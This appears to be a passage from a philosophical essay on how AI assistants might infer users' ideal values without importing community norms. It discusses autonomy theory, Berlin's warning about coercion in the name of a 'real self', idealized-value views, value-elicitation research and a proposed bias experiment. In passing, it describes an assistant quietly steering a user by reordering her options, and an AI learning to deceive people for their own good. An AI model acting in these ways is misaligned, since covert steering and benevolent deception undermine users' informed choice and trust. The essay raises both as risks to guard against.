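Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences can be autonomous. On procedural accounts, this depends on how a person arrived at the preference. If she has reflected on it critically, it can be her own whatever its content. Marilyn Friedman accepts that even a woman who stays in an abusive relationship could meet this standard. On strong substantive accounts, some preferences, such as a preference to be subservient, can never be autonomous. Weaker substantive accounts don't rule out particular preferences, but may require the person to have self-respect.

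Substantive accounts give the answer many people want about the Deferential Wife, but someone has to decide which preferences to rule out, and a system that used its designers' list would introduce the designers' morals. A procedural account is therefore a better guide to what a person endorses, while the substantive objections are more useful for deciding whether an AI should act on that endorsement. An assistant could report that the wife wants to defer and still decline to help her husband exploit her.

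A person can also authorise her own deference. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, argues that someone may autonomously defer, or even submit, at a given moment if she competently authorised this when it began or as it continued. Nadia might decide that for the next six months her mother's doctors and sister will determine where she needs to be. An AI that looked at only one week in the middle would see her obeying them, but not her decision to do so.

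### Acting in the name of a real self

People with power over someone can also misuse a theory about what that person really wants. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative liberty, the absence of interference by others, from positive liberty, being one's own master. He thought the second idea was easy to abuse. If a person is free when her higher or "real" self is in control, her rulers can claim to know what that self wants. They may identify it with something larger than her, such as a church, a nation or a state. They can then ignore her actual wishes, coerce her and tell her that this makes her freer.

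Berlin accepted that coercion could sometimes be for a person's own good, but he objected to the further claim that it isn't coercion because she has unknowingly willed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that many philosophers treat autonomy as what should protect people from paternalism. But if autonomy belongs to a hidden self, anyone who claims to speak for that self can use the person's autonomy to justify coercing her.

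An assistant's help is different if the person says the goal is their own. Suppose Nadia says she wants to call her mother on Wednesdays as well, and asks the assistant to remind her. The assistant isn't coercing her by sending the reminders, because she asked for them and can cancel them.

This reply doesn't cover every case. Nadia said she wanted to be "more devoted", but the assistant would go well beyond that by quietly moving foreign vacancies down her list. She could not easily refuse this influence because she wouldn't know about it. An avowed goal also doesn't account for other people's claims. Helping Huck turn Jim in would not coerce Huck, but it would gravely wrong Jim.

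Berlin's distinction also suggests how an AI should refuse Huck. It could tell him that it will not help because Jim is a person with a right to be free. If it told Huck that he didn't really want to turn Jim in, it would be reasoning like the rulers Berlin describes, though in a good cause.

### What would a better-informed Nadia want?

Many philosophers would look past Nadia's present desires to those of her idealized self. In a 2021 essay on the limits of idealized values, Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, examined the view that something is valuable relative to a person because she would value it if she were idealized in the right way. Carlsmith was drawn to this view partly because it allows people to be mistaken about their own values.

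One of his examples is Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject that passion if she knew it came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. An AI that took her passion at face value would push her toward a norm she would disown if she knew why she held it.

Choosing the right idealization is difficult because the idea of a better-informed self does not pick out a single set of values. Carlsmith points out that people may end up with different values depending on the order in which they learn things. Suppose Nadia first spends a month with someone who nursed a dying parent, and then a month with engineers who love their work abroad. She might reach a different conclusion if she met them in the reverse order. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows that the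 novel would convert her can't tell from this whether it would give her insight or brainwash her.

Nadia could choose the procedure herself, but if she is torn about her mother, she may also be torn about how to settle the question. Asking what procedure she would choose if idealized is circular, since it assumes we already know how to idealize her. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting system by using the best voting system. The idealized Nadia's approval of the process that produced her isn't enough either, since a thoroughly brainwashed Nadia might approve too.

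Carlsmith's last worry is that this approach makes people too passive. Someone who always asks what her idealized self would choose treats her values as facts to discover, when she may have to create them by choosing. Even if every better-informed version of Nadia would take the job, she could still decide to be someone who stays. He suggests treating hypothetical selves as advisers. Their advice can be useful because their disagreements may have limits. Different versions of Nadia may disagree about the job, but perhaps no plausible version wants her mother to be lonely and frightened.

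David Enoch raised a more basic objection in 2005, asking why we should idealize at all. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains Enoch's argument with the example of a watch. Changing a watch's batteries makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no such reason to improve it. Similarly, if people's desires determine what is good for them, Enoch sees no reason to improve those desires first. Philosophers who do so may just be adjusting the theory until it gives the answers they already wanted.

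Sobel replies that people often misunderstand what they desire. A woman may long to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they would make each other miserable, so she desires the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Accurate information makes a desire more truly a desire for its actual object. Sobel therefore thinks that someone who believes desires determine a person's good can justify idealizing those desires without an independent standard of what is good. Similarly, a taster has reason to rinse her mouth between ice creams even without a separate standard of which ones are good.

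Sobel's reply works well for facts about the options. Nadia might picture caring for her mother as long talks in the kitchen, when most of it would be paperwork and laundry, and finding this out would make her preference better informed. But Betty learns where her passion came from and nothing new about the cause itself, so Sobel's argument doesn't explain why she should give up the passion. A better explanation is that Betty also cares about her reasons for caring, and doesn't want to be someone who adopts causes to impress Beatrice. Someone without that concern could learn the same fact and keep the passion.

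Enoch's watch analogy also helps separate two tasks for an AI. The first is learning what Nadia endorses today. That is a fact about her that doesn't depend on the AI, so getting better evidence about it is like putting a new battery in the watch. The second is estimating what she would endorse if her knowledge or character changed, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, and this needs a separate justification.

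### Testing an ideal

Based on these arguments, one could test whether someone endorses an ideal by telling her where it came from, showing her other ways to live, or asking whether she would still want it if nobody would ever know. The table gives plausible guesses about how some of the people discussed would respond. It also includes the Pirzadi, a community of Sufi women in India described by the philosopher Uma Narayan. They live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They know that this limits their education and movement, but they value the modesty and social standing that go with it.

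| Ideal | After learning its origin | After hearing alternatives | With no audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betty's devotion to her cause | Drops it | Might keep it | Probably drops it |
| Huck's wish to do right by turning Jim in | Probably keeps it | Might not understand them | Keeps it |
| The wife's deference | Might keep it proudly | Probably keeps it | Unclear, since without her husband there is nobody to defer to |
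| Pirzadi veiling | Keep it | Keep it | Loses much of its point |

The test of learning where an ideal came from works for Betty because she didn't know and would mind. Huck already knows that he learned his morality from the people around him; he only thinks he learned it too late. The test can also remove sound ideals. Every value comes from somewhere, and Carlsmith notes that people would have become attached to a different family or home town if they had grown up elsewhere. Nadia might drop her devotion out of annoyance at her aunts, though by now it is as much hers as her accent. The AI would also usually be guessing about the origin, and telling someone that she only wants something in order to fit in pushes her strongly against it, especially if the guess is wrong.

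Hearing about an alternative helps someone who has never thought of it, but only if they can take it seriously. Bennett observes that Huck can't imagine having any morality except the one he learned. When that morality conflicts with his feelings, he gives up morality altogether instead of revising it. Someone like Vasanti might know of women who have left their husbands and still see no way to leave her own. Offering her an income and a safe place to live would test what she endorses better than telling her a story.

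Alternatives can also change a person's values instead of revealing them, as the egoist novel does. And no one can try every life from the same starting point. Sobel argued in earlier work that someone who has already had many first kisses can't find out what another would have been like as her very first. Similarly, Nadia can't try moving abroad and then try staying as someone who has never left.

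An AI can't remove a person's inner audience, in Moretti and Higgins's sense, by promising privacy. Huck still feels guilty about wronging Miss Watson when he is on a raft in the middle of a river. Taking away the audience should reveal which ideals people profess for approval, but privacy removes only the outer audience, and the AI may become an audience itself.

The audience test also misjudges people whose ideals concern their place among others. The Pirzadi women value what veiling signifies to their community, so it would lose much of its purpose if nobody could see it. Someone with a relational self may count a parent's wishes among the things she cares about. Nadia might see no point in a visit her mother would never know about, because it would comfort nobody, but that wouldn't mean she wanted only approval.

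A failed test is therefore a reason to ask more questions, not to remove the ideal from a person's profile. A passed test is also evidence, but weaker than it looks, because someone who has never learned to question her upbringing can pass easily. Endorsement requires thought, so the fact that Huck has never properly considered his ideal seems to be some reason to doubt that he endorses it. But Huck is bad at abstract thinking, and so are many people whose decency nobody disputes. If we counted ideals as people's own only after they had done moral philosophy, most people would have hardly any ideals of their own.

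### The case for convention

Convention may contain knowledge that no individual has. Edmund Burke, writing against the French Revolution in 1790, thought people should draw on the accumulated experience of nations and ages instead of relying on their own small stock of reason. Nadia has never cared for a dying parent, but her aunts have. If they tell her that daughters who stayed away regretted it, she has learned something, even if she dislikes how they put it.

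How far this argument holds depends on what experience has tested. A custom can last because it works well for everyone, or because the people it harms have no power to change it, as with slavery, which lasted for centuries. The aunts' knowledge may also be out of date, since they could never video call every evening or fly home every six weeks.

Bennett gives a different reason to value principles. People's sympathies come and go, and principles can help them act well when they are feeling mean, depressed or angry. When a frightened child screams at the sight of the doctor, a parent who acted only on sympathy might send the doctor away. A rule like "call your mother on Sundays" may help Nadia on a Sunday when she feels only irritation.

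Bennett thinks people should also check their principles against their sympathies. He compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who organised the murder of millions in the name of a vile morality. Himmler thought it showed strength to keep one's human feelings while acting against them, and he suffered stomach convulsions that his doctor blamed on the conflict. He should have followed those feelings. But Bennett thinks principle should sometimes override sympathy. For example, he thinks someone who fought for the Allies in the Second World War was right not to let the war's individual horrors make him a pacifist.

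Norms also protect people other than the person following them. Nadia's mother may be too ill to argue her own case, and the expectation that children will help their parents gives her some protection. This is a good reason for an assistant to mention her mother's needs when it helps Nadia plan, but it isn't evidence that Nadia wants to stay. An assistant that considers both her mother's needs and Nadia's wishes should distinguish between them, because Nadia can't weigh or dispute a duty as a duty if the assistant presents it as her own wish.

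Finally, people may embrace a convention freely. The Pirzadi women know what they give up by living in seclusion, and Narayan objects to treating women like them as dupes of patriarchy. Their choice is not completely free, since they might lose their families if they chose otherwise, but very few people choose how to live without risking any such loss. An AI that discounted every traditional ideal would misrepresent these women as badly as one that imposed the tradition on women who hate it.

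### Should an AI learn morality first?

Some of the pull toward convention could come from the order in which developers teach an AI about values. Sharadin (2024) argues in *Morality first?* that developers tend to concentrate on moral values, such as avoiding harm, and treat other values as an afterthought. He doubts the three assumptions that together would justify this approach: that moral values are more important than others, that methods for teaching them work equally well for other values, and that different kinds of values mostly compete by outweighing one another.

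Moral considerations don't always outweigh others, since a slightly disrespectful act might greatly improve someone's life. They also aren't always the most important for safety, because an AI that is careless about the truth can be very dangerous. Methods that work for teaching a system about morality may not work for other values. Written descriptions can teach it a good deal about harm, but perhaps much less about the taste of chocolate.

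The last assumption matters most for Nadia. Sharadin argues that values can strengthen or weaken one another as well as compete. A joke at someone's expense may be funnier if the target is a terrible person, and less funny if people love the target. Similarly, a visit from a resentful daughter may be worth less to her mother than a cheerful phone call from abroad. A system that learned about duty first and happiness later might treat the visit as a fixed moral gain and Nadia's resentment as a separate loss, and so misjudge even what devotion requires.

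Sharadin presents the idea that values are interwoven in this way as a respectable view that developers would be rash to ignore, though he does not try to prove it. His alternative is for an AI to learn about all kinds of values together, which he admits would be much harder. This approach also would not settle what the AI should do when those values conflict. Developers would have to make the trade-offs themselves or show them to users. For example, a planning assistant could tell Nadia that one plan gives her more time with her mother and another gives her a better career, and let her decide.

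Developers can still have good reasons to teach certain moral limits early, such as a refusal to help slave hunters. Those limits apply to what the AI will do for anyone, and it is risky for the AI to use the same moral training to infer what a particular person wants. People's ideal selves also include being calm, creative and happy, so an AI that attends mainly to their moral side will portray them as more dutiful than they are.

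### What the pull means for Nadia

We can now give a verdict on each possible meaning of Nadia's "ideally I would be a more devoted daughter". Suppose again that the prevailing norm gives caring for her mother a weight of 8.

If she has thought about what devotion would cost and endorses a weight of 8, an AI that estimates 8 has made no error, even though she learned the ideal from her aunts. Steering her toward independence would be a mistake, even if the designers thought it enlightened. If the AI has reason to think her mother is exploiting her, it should say so openly and not pretend that she never wanted to help.

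If she means only that devotion would be nice, her ideal might have a weight of 7 while she endorses 4. An AI that aimed at 7 would move her three quarters of the way to the norm, even if it had measured her ideal self perfectly. The same goes for an ideal that she has but wishes she didn't. In both cases the pull is an error, caused by treating an ideal as a decision.

If she is repeating what her inner audience expects, the AI would be wrong to record those expectations as her own values, and equally wrong to assume that she rejects them. When someone points out that she sounds like her aunts, she may be appalled, or she may say that her aunts are right. Until she has considered whether she agrees with them, the AI has evidence only of which views she has heard.

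If the listener, not the speaker, supplied the meaning, the pull is an error whichever direction it goes in. Her oldest friend or her colleague could have understood her correctly, but only by luck. It is still an error when the listener's morals are better than the speaker's, as ours would be if we were listening to Huck.

Nadia may also not have decided how much devotion matters to her. In that case there is no settled weight for the AI to estimate, and Carlsmith's point about choice applies, since she will have to decide. An assistant that fills in a number for her, whether from her aunts or from people who admire independence, makes part of that decision for her.

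## Can an AI learn ideals without importing the norm?

Designers have several ways to keep a community's norms out of an AI's estimate of someone's ideals. Each counters a particular source of bias but has a drawback, and some can reintroduce the norm in another way.

### Asking better questions

If people tend to answer as others expect, an assistant can ask about those expectations separately. It might ask Nadia how much weight she would ideally give to caring for her mother, and later how much her family thinks she should give. Van Grootel and colleagues used a similar pair of questions to compare Belgian students' own ideal man with the one they attributed to their peers. Answers of 4 and 8 would show that Nadia sees a difference. Answers of 8 and 8 would be less informative, because she may agree with her family or may never have separated their view from her own. The assistant should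 ask for her own ideal first, since thinking about her family's view may lead her to repeat it or exaggerate how far she differs from it.

Promising Nadia that her family will never see her answers removes one reason to inflate them, but she may still adjust them for the AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied how people act when they believe their choices will train an AI. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, people who believed they were training an AI were more likely to seek a fair share, even at a cost to themselves. They kept doing so after the researchers told them that the training had stopped. So if Nadia knows that an assistant is learning from her answers,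 she may describe the ideals she thinks an AI should learn. Hiding the purpose from her would be dishonest, so designers have to accept some of this effect.

To avoid supplying its own meaning of "devoted", an assistant can ask the person for reasons and examples. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that does this and keeps a separate model of each person's values. In the main study, 21 participants taught it what they meant by "respectful" behaviour, using a simulated farm where an agent picks apples among orchards belonging to different agents. Participants said whether examples of the agent's behaviour were respectful and why. A language model then suggested which features they seemed to be relying on and which others they might consider, and they replied. The system next asked about the example for which its prediction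 was most uncertain. Across this study and another with nine people, on dilemmas for self-driving cars, the system was 9 to 12 percent more accurate than a version without the reflective dialogue.

Asking people for reasons favours conventional ideals, because communities give their members reasons for following norms much more often than reasons for breaking them. An assistant that trusted only the ideals people could defend would have sided with Huck's conscience. Assistants should therefore also ask about particular occasions, such as the last time Nadia felt she had been a good daughter.

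Asking again when evidence is thin helps with gaps that the system would otherwise fill from an average or from its training. But the system has to notice the gap. Blair and colleagues measured uncertainty as

*U* = 1 − |*p* − *q*|,

where *p* is the model's probability that an example fits the person's value and *q* its probability that it doesn't. If *p* is 0.55 and *q* is 0.45, *U* is 0.9 and the system has good reason to ask. But suppose a model has learned from its training text that devoted daughters live near their mothers. It might put *p* at 0.95 before Nadia has said anything about where she wants to live. *U* would then be only 0.1, and the question might never come up. A safer rule would be to ask whenever little of the evidence on a topic has come from the person herself.

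Asking often enough to eliminate shrinkage would be tedious. With the figures used earlier, the pull toward the group average after *n* answers is 1/(1 + *n*/2), so reducing it to a tenth takes 18 answers about devotion. A designer could instead give more weight to the distinctive part of a person's ideals. But taking Nadia's single answer of 4.8 at face value would let her mood at the time distort the estimate, and increasing her departure from the mean by half would put her at 4.1, which exaggerates her independence.

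The assistant would do better to track its uncertainty. After one answer its best estimate is 5.73, but if ideals and errors follow bell curves, the 95 percent range runs from about 4.6 to 6.9. The daughter could therefore be anything from unusually independent to unusually devoted. The assistant can set up a Wednesday reminder without knowing where she falls, but it should find out before it helps her decide about the job.

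### Letting people correct the profile

A person who can see the ideals an AI has attributed to her can delete the ones that came from a rater or from the model's training. Nadia, for example, could quickly delete "wants to live near her mother." But a profile can also influence the person who reads it, like the man who started to agree with a model's incorrect inference that he cared little about national stability.

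*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) provides experimental evidence of a similar effect. In its fourth study, 201 people chose between taking one box and taking two in each of five rounds. An AI predicted each choice, and people learned afterwards whether it had been right. They did not know that its predictions followed a fixed policy. When the AI always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose over the rounds because people changed their behaviour. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. Someone who saw only the rising accuracy might have concluded that the AI was learning about the participants.

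An assistant can reduce this risk by asking Nadia to describe her ideals herself before it shows her a profile, and by leaving a blank where it has no evidence. It should also record who first proposed each ideal. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Full-Stack Alignment* that after long conversations it becomes hard to distinguish what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted.

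### Which value is wiser?

An AI that serves millions of people also needs general guidance on how to treat them, which its developers could seek from the public. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, proposed a way to do this without averaging people's values. They argued that averaging ignores differences in people's circumstances and cuts off moral learning, choosing "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

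By a value they mean a criterion that people use in making choices and that matters to them for more than practical reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open, but only the wish for an intimate place reflects a value. Klingefjord and colleagues tested their method, moral graph elicitation, on 500 Americans who were representative of the country in age, sex and politics. It works like this:

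1. Each participant picks a question that a user might ask a chatbot. The choices were a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, a parent's question about a son who won't do his homework, and a question about the weapons that the January 6 rioters used.
2. A chatbot based on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, interviews the participant about what should guide the answer. If the participant offers a slogan, it asks about choices they have made or people they admire, to find out what they pay attention to.
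3. The chatbot summarises this on a "values card", which the participant can edit. In the trial, 97 percent of participants got as far as a card.
4. The system merges cards that express the same value. This left 85 values.
5. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three and judges whether the person in the story became wiser.
6. Where a majority says yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one, for that kind of situation. The 85 values and 100 arrows formed the moral graph.
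7. PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, finds the winning values. A value ranks highly if many arrows lead to it, especially from other values that rank highly.

The process took a median of 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their value's position in the graph was fair. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 people, on Pol.is, a platform where participants vote on one another's statements. Moral graph elicitation scored higher on every relevant question about trust in the process and its result.

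Some evidence suggests that the method does more than count votes. "Informed autonomy" was the most common value among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. As more people's judgments came in, this value rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in the count of direct votes. The graph may therefore have picked up something that people with relevant experience knew and others didn't. But this is one value on one question, and respect for informed choice is not an unusual ideal in the United States.

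Moral graph elicitation can't get beyond what most participants consider wise, because each arrow needs a majority. Suppose researchers had tried it in Huck's Missouri, with a story about a boy who outgrows his soft feelings for a runaway slave and learns to respect property. Most of Huck's neighbours would have said that the boy had become wiser. The method can promote a value that few people hold if most people recognise it as an improvement when they read about it. It therefore aggregates judgments about wisdom rather than the values themselves, but prevailing norms can shape both.

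The stories also closely resemble those in the true-self experiments, so participants' politics may affect which changes they see as wiser. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could check for this by showing other participants a story in which the same person changes in the opposite direction, and seeing whether they call that wiser too.

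One published interview shows how a norm can enter even earlier. A participant began by saying that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. By the end, the chatbot had written her a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their faiths would violate her own. The chatbot replied that her card would not guide conversations with all users, and she accepted it for "fellow Christians" only. Her value then joined a branch of the graph whose winning value was "faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises individual conscience.

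Klingefjord and colleagues see this as evidence that their method gets beneath ideology to what people really care about. But the card was more tolerant than the woman, so it described her as closer to mainstream American opinion than she was. They also say in an appendix that 89 percent of people whose value lost endorsed the winning value over their own. But the question they describe asked only whether a participant's own value had ended up in a fair position, and someone can accept a result as fair without preferring the value that won.

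The interview is more useful than the vote for learning about Nadia. It might reveal that when she thinks about devotion, she pays attention to whether her mother has someone to laugh with rather than how many miles apart they live, and no one else has to judge whether that is wise.

### From values cards to institutions

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and colleagues extend this approach to companies, markets and governments. They start from a problem close to Nadia's. When someone puts a career before relationships, the choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. They propose "thick models of value", which set rules for what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold. Values cards are one example.

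An assistant of this kind would help people clarify their values and let them inspect and dispute its record of them. If a user said she wanted to live healthily, it would ask whether she cared about energy and enjoyment or mainly about her test results. Edelman and colleagues also imagine intermediaries that pay AI companies according to how much their customers' lives improve, judged by the customers' own values, and AI representatives that use moral graphs to negotiate for the public when events move too fast for a vote.

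Thick models can also include a test for whether a change of values is an improvement, such as when a new value corrects an error or omission in an old one. Edelman and colleagues allow improvement to be judged from the perspective of the person who holds the value or that of the moral community. If the assistant used Nadia's perspective, it could recognise her growth without consulting her aunts, but if it used the community's, it would measure her growth by the prevailing norm.

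Rules about what counts as a value can also exclude too much. Edelman and colleagues give "Family Values" as an example of a slogan that may express loyalty to a political tribe or stand for a more complex position. Nadia's cousin might use the phrase for an ideal she has thought about for years, and a system that filtered out the slogan would lose her ideal too. Edelman and colleagues say thick models are still mostly theoretical. They also say it is an open question how to tell whether an AI is giving someone genuine moral help or subtly manipulating them.

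### Standards for an assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) want an AI to meet standards that suit its role, negotiated by the people it affects, rather than target anyone's preferences, even ideal ones. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. They point out that people's preferences change, depend on what others prefer, and may reflect oppressive norms.

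They suggest that a good assistant:

- does not assume it knows what a person wants, or that a preference in one context carries over to another;
- accepts that some choices are hard, and helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best;
- respects the person's values and lets them change, without manipulating them;
- respects other people, and refuses to harm them directly.

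Such an assistant would set out what the job and the illness would each require of Nadia, and leave the decision to her. It would still have to learn what she wants, so it could still make all the errors described earlier. But they would do less damage, because the assistant would not be trying to optimise her life according to its estimate.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that current training is already closer to this than people usually think. When companies pay people to rate an AI's replies, they typically ask whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether the rater would enjoy it.

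Standards for a role are norms too, so this approach makes the norm visible but doesn't end conformity. Suppose the public agreed that an assistant should mention the needs of dependants whenever it helps someone plan a move. The assistant would raise her mother's needs with Nadia as a consideration, but its estimate of what she endorses would stay at 4. She could read the rule, disagree with it and campaign against it, none of which she could do if her aunts' expectations were hidden in a profile of her ideal self. The rule would therefore not be a bias in the sense used here, though it could still push millions of people in the same direction.

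Kazeev and Phan object that people with harmful norms may negotiate those norms into the standard. They cite an estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide believe parents need physical punishment to raise a child properly. In some countries, a majority believes this. Parents there might agree on an assistant that recommends smacking, and children would have no part in the negotiation.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a partial answer by favouring standards that nobody affected could reasonably reject. They also suggest that when people disagree about what is harmful, the views of those most at risk should sometimes be given more weight, though this would help children only if somebody spoke for them.

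Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when no agreement exists, an AI could use norms that people would hypothetically agree to. But somebody has to estimate those norms, and could read prevailing norms into the estimate, just as a rater might read them into Nadia's ideals. They also suggest that people can each have an AI that follows their own goals, provided its use has little effect on anyone else. Nadia's decision affects her mother a great deal and her aunts only slightly, so the aunts would have a weak claim to decide how her assistant behaves.

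### Cruel and self-destructive ideals

An AI that learns unusual ideals accurately will also learn cruel ones. A landlord's ideal self might be much more ruthless than he is, at 6 on a scale where the average ideal is 2. If the AI has only one answer from him and shrinks it toward the average, as it did Nadia's, it will estimate his ideal at 3.3 and help him be only that ruthless, so the pull toward convention will protect his tenants.

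But it does so by accident. The same system would tone down the ideals of someone exceptionally generous, and it would protect the tenants less as it learned more about the landlord. It would also underestimate how dangerous he is, so if he asked for a firm letter to a family behind on their rent, it might assume he meant well.

A better approach is to leave the estimate alone and limit the AI's actions. The assistant can record that the landlord wants to frighten the family into leaving and still refuse to write the threat. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend such a limit, under which an assistant promotes its user's interests without harming or endangering others. They compare it to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which permits interference with a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Many such limits will coincide with conventional morality, since most communities condemn cruelty.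 But they don't distort the AI's picture of the landlord, because they aren't part of its estimate of what he wants.

Limits that protect others don't cover someone whose ideal is to be dangerously thin. The assistant should first find out whether she endorses the ideal, since she may wish she didn't have it. If she does endorse it, a more accurate estimate of her ideal won't resolve the conflict between respecting her wishes and protecting her. The assistant could decline to plan her fasting and raise concerns about her health. This is paternalistic, but she can see it and argue with it. Rewriting her profile to say that she really wants to be healthy would be the abuse that Berlin described.

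Kazeev and Phan add that an AI trained only to produce good outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good. Their honesty constraint rules this out but lets the AI choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest clinician can. An assistant could still quietly reorder Nadia's vacancies under that constraint, so it also needs a rule against steering people in ways they can't see.

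### An experiment to detect the pull

To find out whether an AI pulls people toward convention, researchers would need to know what each person endorses, what that person thinks their community expects, and what the AI infers.

Researchers could recruit several hundred adults with ageing parents from two communities with different expectations of grown children. Participants would first privately rate, from 0 to 10, how much weight they would ideally give to a parent's care. On another day, they would rate how much their community expects. Over the next few weeks, they would think about what providing that care would require them to give up and read accounts by people who had chosen differently. They would then state the weight they endorse, and state it again two weeks later. The researchers would withhold all these answers from the AI, which would estimate the endorsed weight from other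 material, such as diaries and everyday conversations with a chatbot.

The analysis follows from the earlier definition of bias:

*t* − *e* = *a* + *b*(*n* − *e*) + noise.

The left side is the AI's error. On the right, *a* is any shift that affects everyone equally, and *b* is the pull toward the norm *n*. If *b* is positive, errors should be larger for people who are further from the norm. But an AI that merely overestimates how dutiful people are can also be wrong about Nadia, so the sample must include people who exceed the norm as well as people who fall short of it. With a norm of 8, different faults would produce these average estimates:

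| What the AI does | Person endorses 4 | Person endorses 8 | Person endorses 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates without bias | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Moves everyone halfway to the norm | 6 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Adds a point for everyone | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Moves everyone halfway to the maximum of 10 | 7 | 9 | 9.5 |

Only a pull toward the norm lowers the estimate for the person who endorses 9.

Careless analysis could find a pull where none exists. If a participant states a weight that is too low, a correct AI estimate will look too high and the norm will look further above her than it is, so errors and distances from the norm will rise together. For example, if the true distances have a variance of 4 and the slips in people's statements have a variance of 1, a perfect AI will appear to have a *b* of 0.2. Researchers can avoid this by using one of the participant's two statements to calculate the AI's error and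 the other to calculate her distance from the norm. If the slips in the two statements are unrelated, a perfect AI will have a *b* of 0, although with these variances a real pull will look about a fifth smaller than it is.

The AI may also be leaning toward something other than the norm. Psychologists face a similar problem when they study how people judge one another. *Love Lost in Translation*, a study of how people who avoid closeness misread their partners' positive emotions, uses a method called the truth and bias model. It separates how closely judgments track the truth from whether they err in one direction, and from whether the judge projects their own feelings onto the partner. For an AI, the counterpart of projection would be a lean toward the answer it gives about someone it knows nothing about. The following comparisons would help separate the possibilities:

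| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| People with similar endorsed ideals in the two communities | Whether estimates follow the local norm or the same default everywhere |
| People who misjudge what their peers want | Whether the AI leans toward the expected norm or the actual average ideal |
| The same AI with and without information about the person | How much of the error comes from its default |
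| Human raters from each community, given the same material | Whether people make the same errors |
| Participants who reflect alone, with an AI or not at all | Whether reflection changes the ideals that serve as the standard |

The last comparison matters because reflection could make people more conventional. Someone who has to justify an ideal may choose one that is easier to defend. An AI that guides the reflection may also influence the person. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that language models with a duty-based or a utilitarian outlook changed the moral inclinations of people who used them. The researchers also had participants rate 11 proposed policies on topics such as public health and civil liberties, to look for effects beyond the original moral questions.

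If reflection pulled participants toward the norm, the experiment would underestimate the AI's bias. Suppose Nadia endorses a weight of 4, the norm is 8 and the AI estimates 6, so *b* is one half. If conversations with an AI interviewer move her stated weight to 5, the same estimate gives a *b* of one third. The AI then looks more accurate because another AI has changed her answer.

Randomly assigning people to reflect with an AI or to write down their thoughts alone would show whether the AI group ended up closer to the norm. If the people who wrote alone also moved toward the norm, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might have discovered that they agreed with it or merely run out of arguments against it. Asking them again after several months would show whether the change had lasted.

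Researchers should also vary whether participants' answers will train an AI, and truthfully tell each participant whether theirs will. The two conditions would need different people, because participants in Treiman and colleagues' study kept behaving more fairly even after the training had ended.
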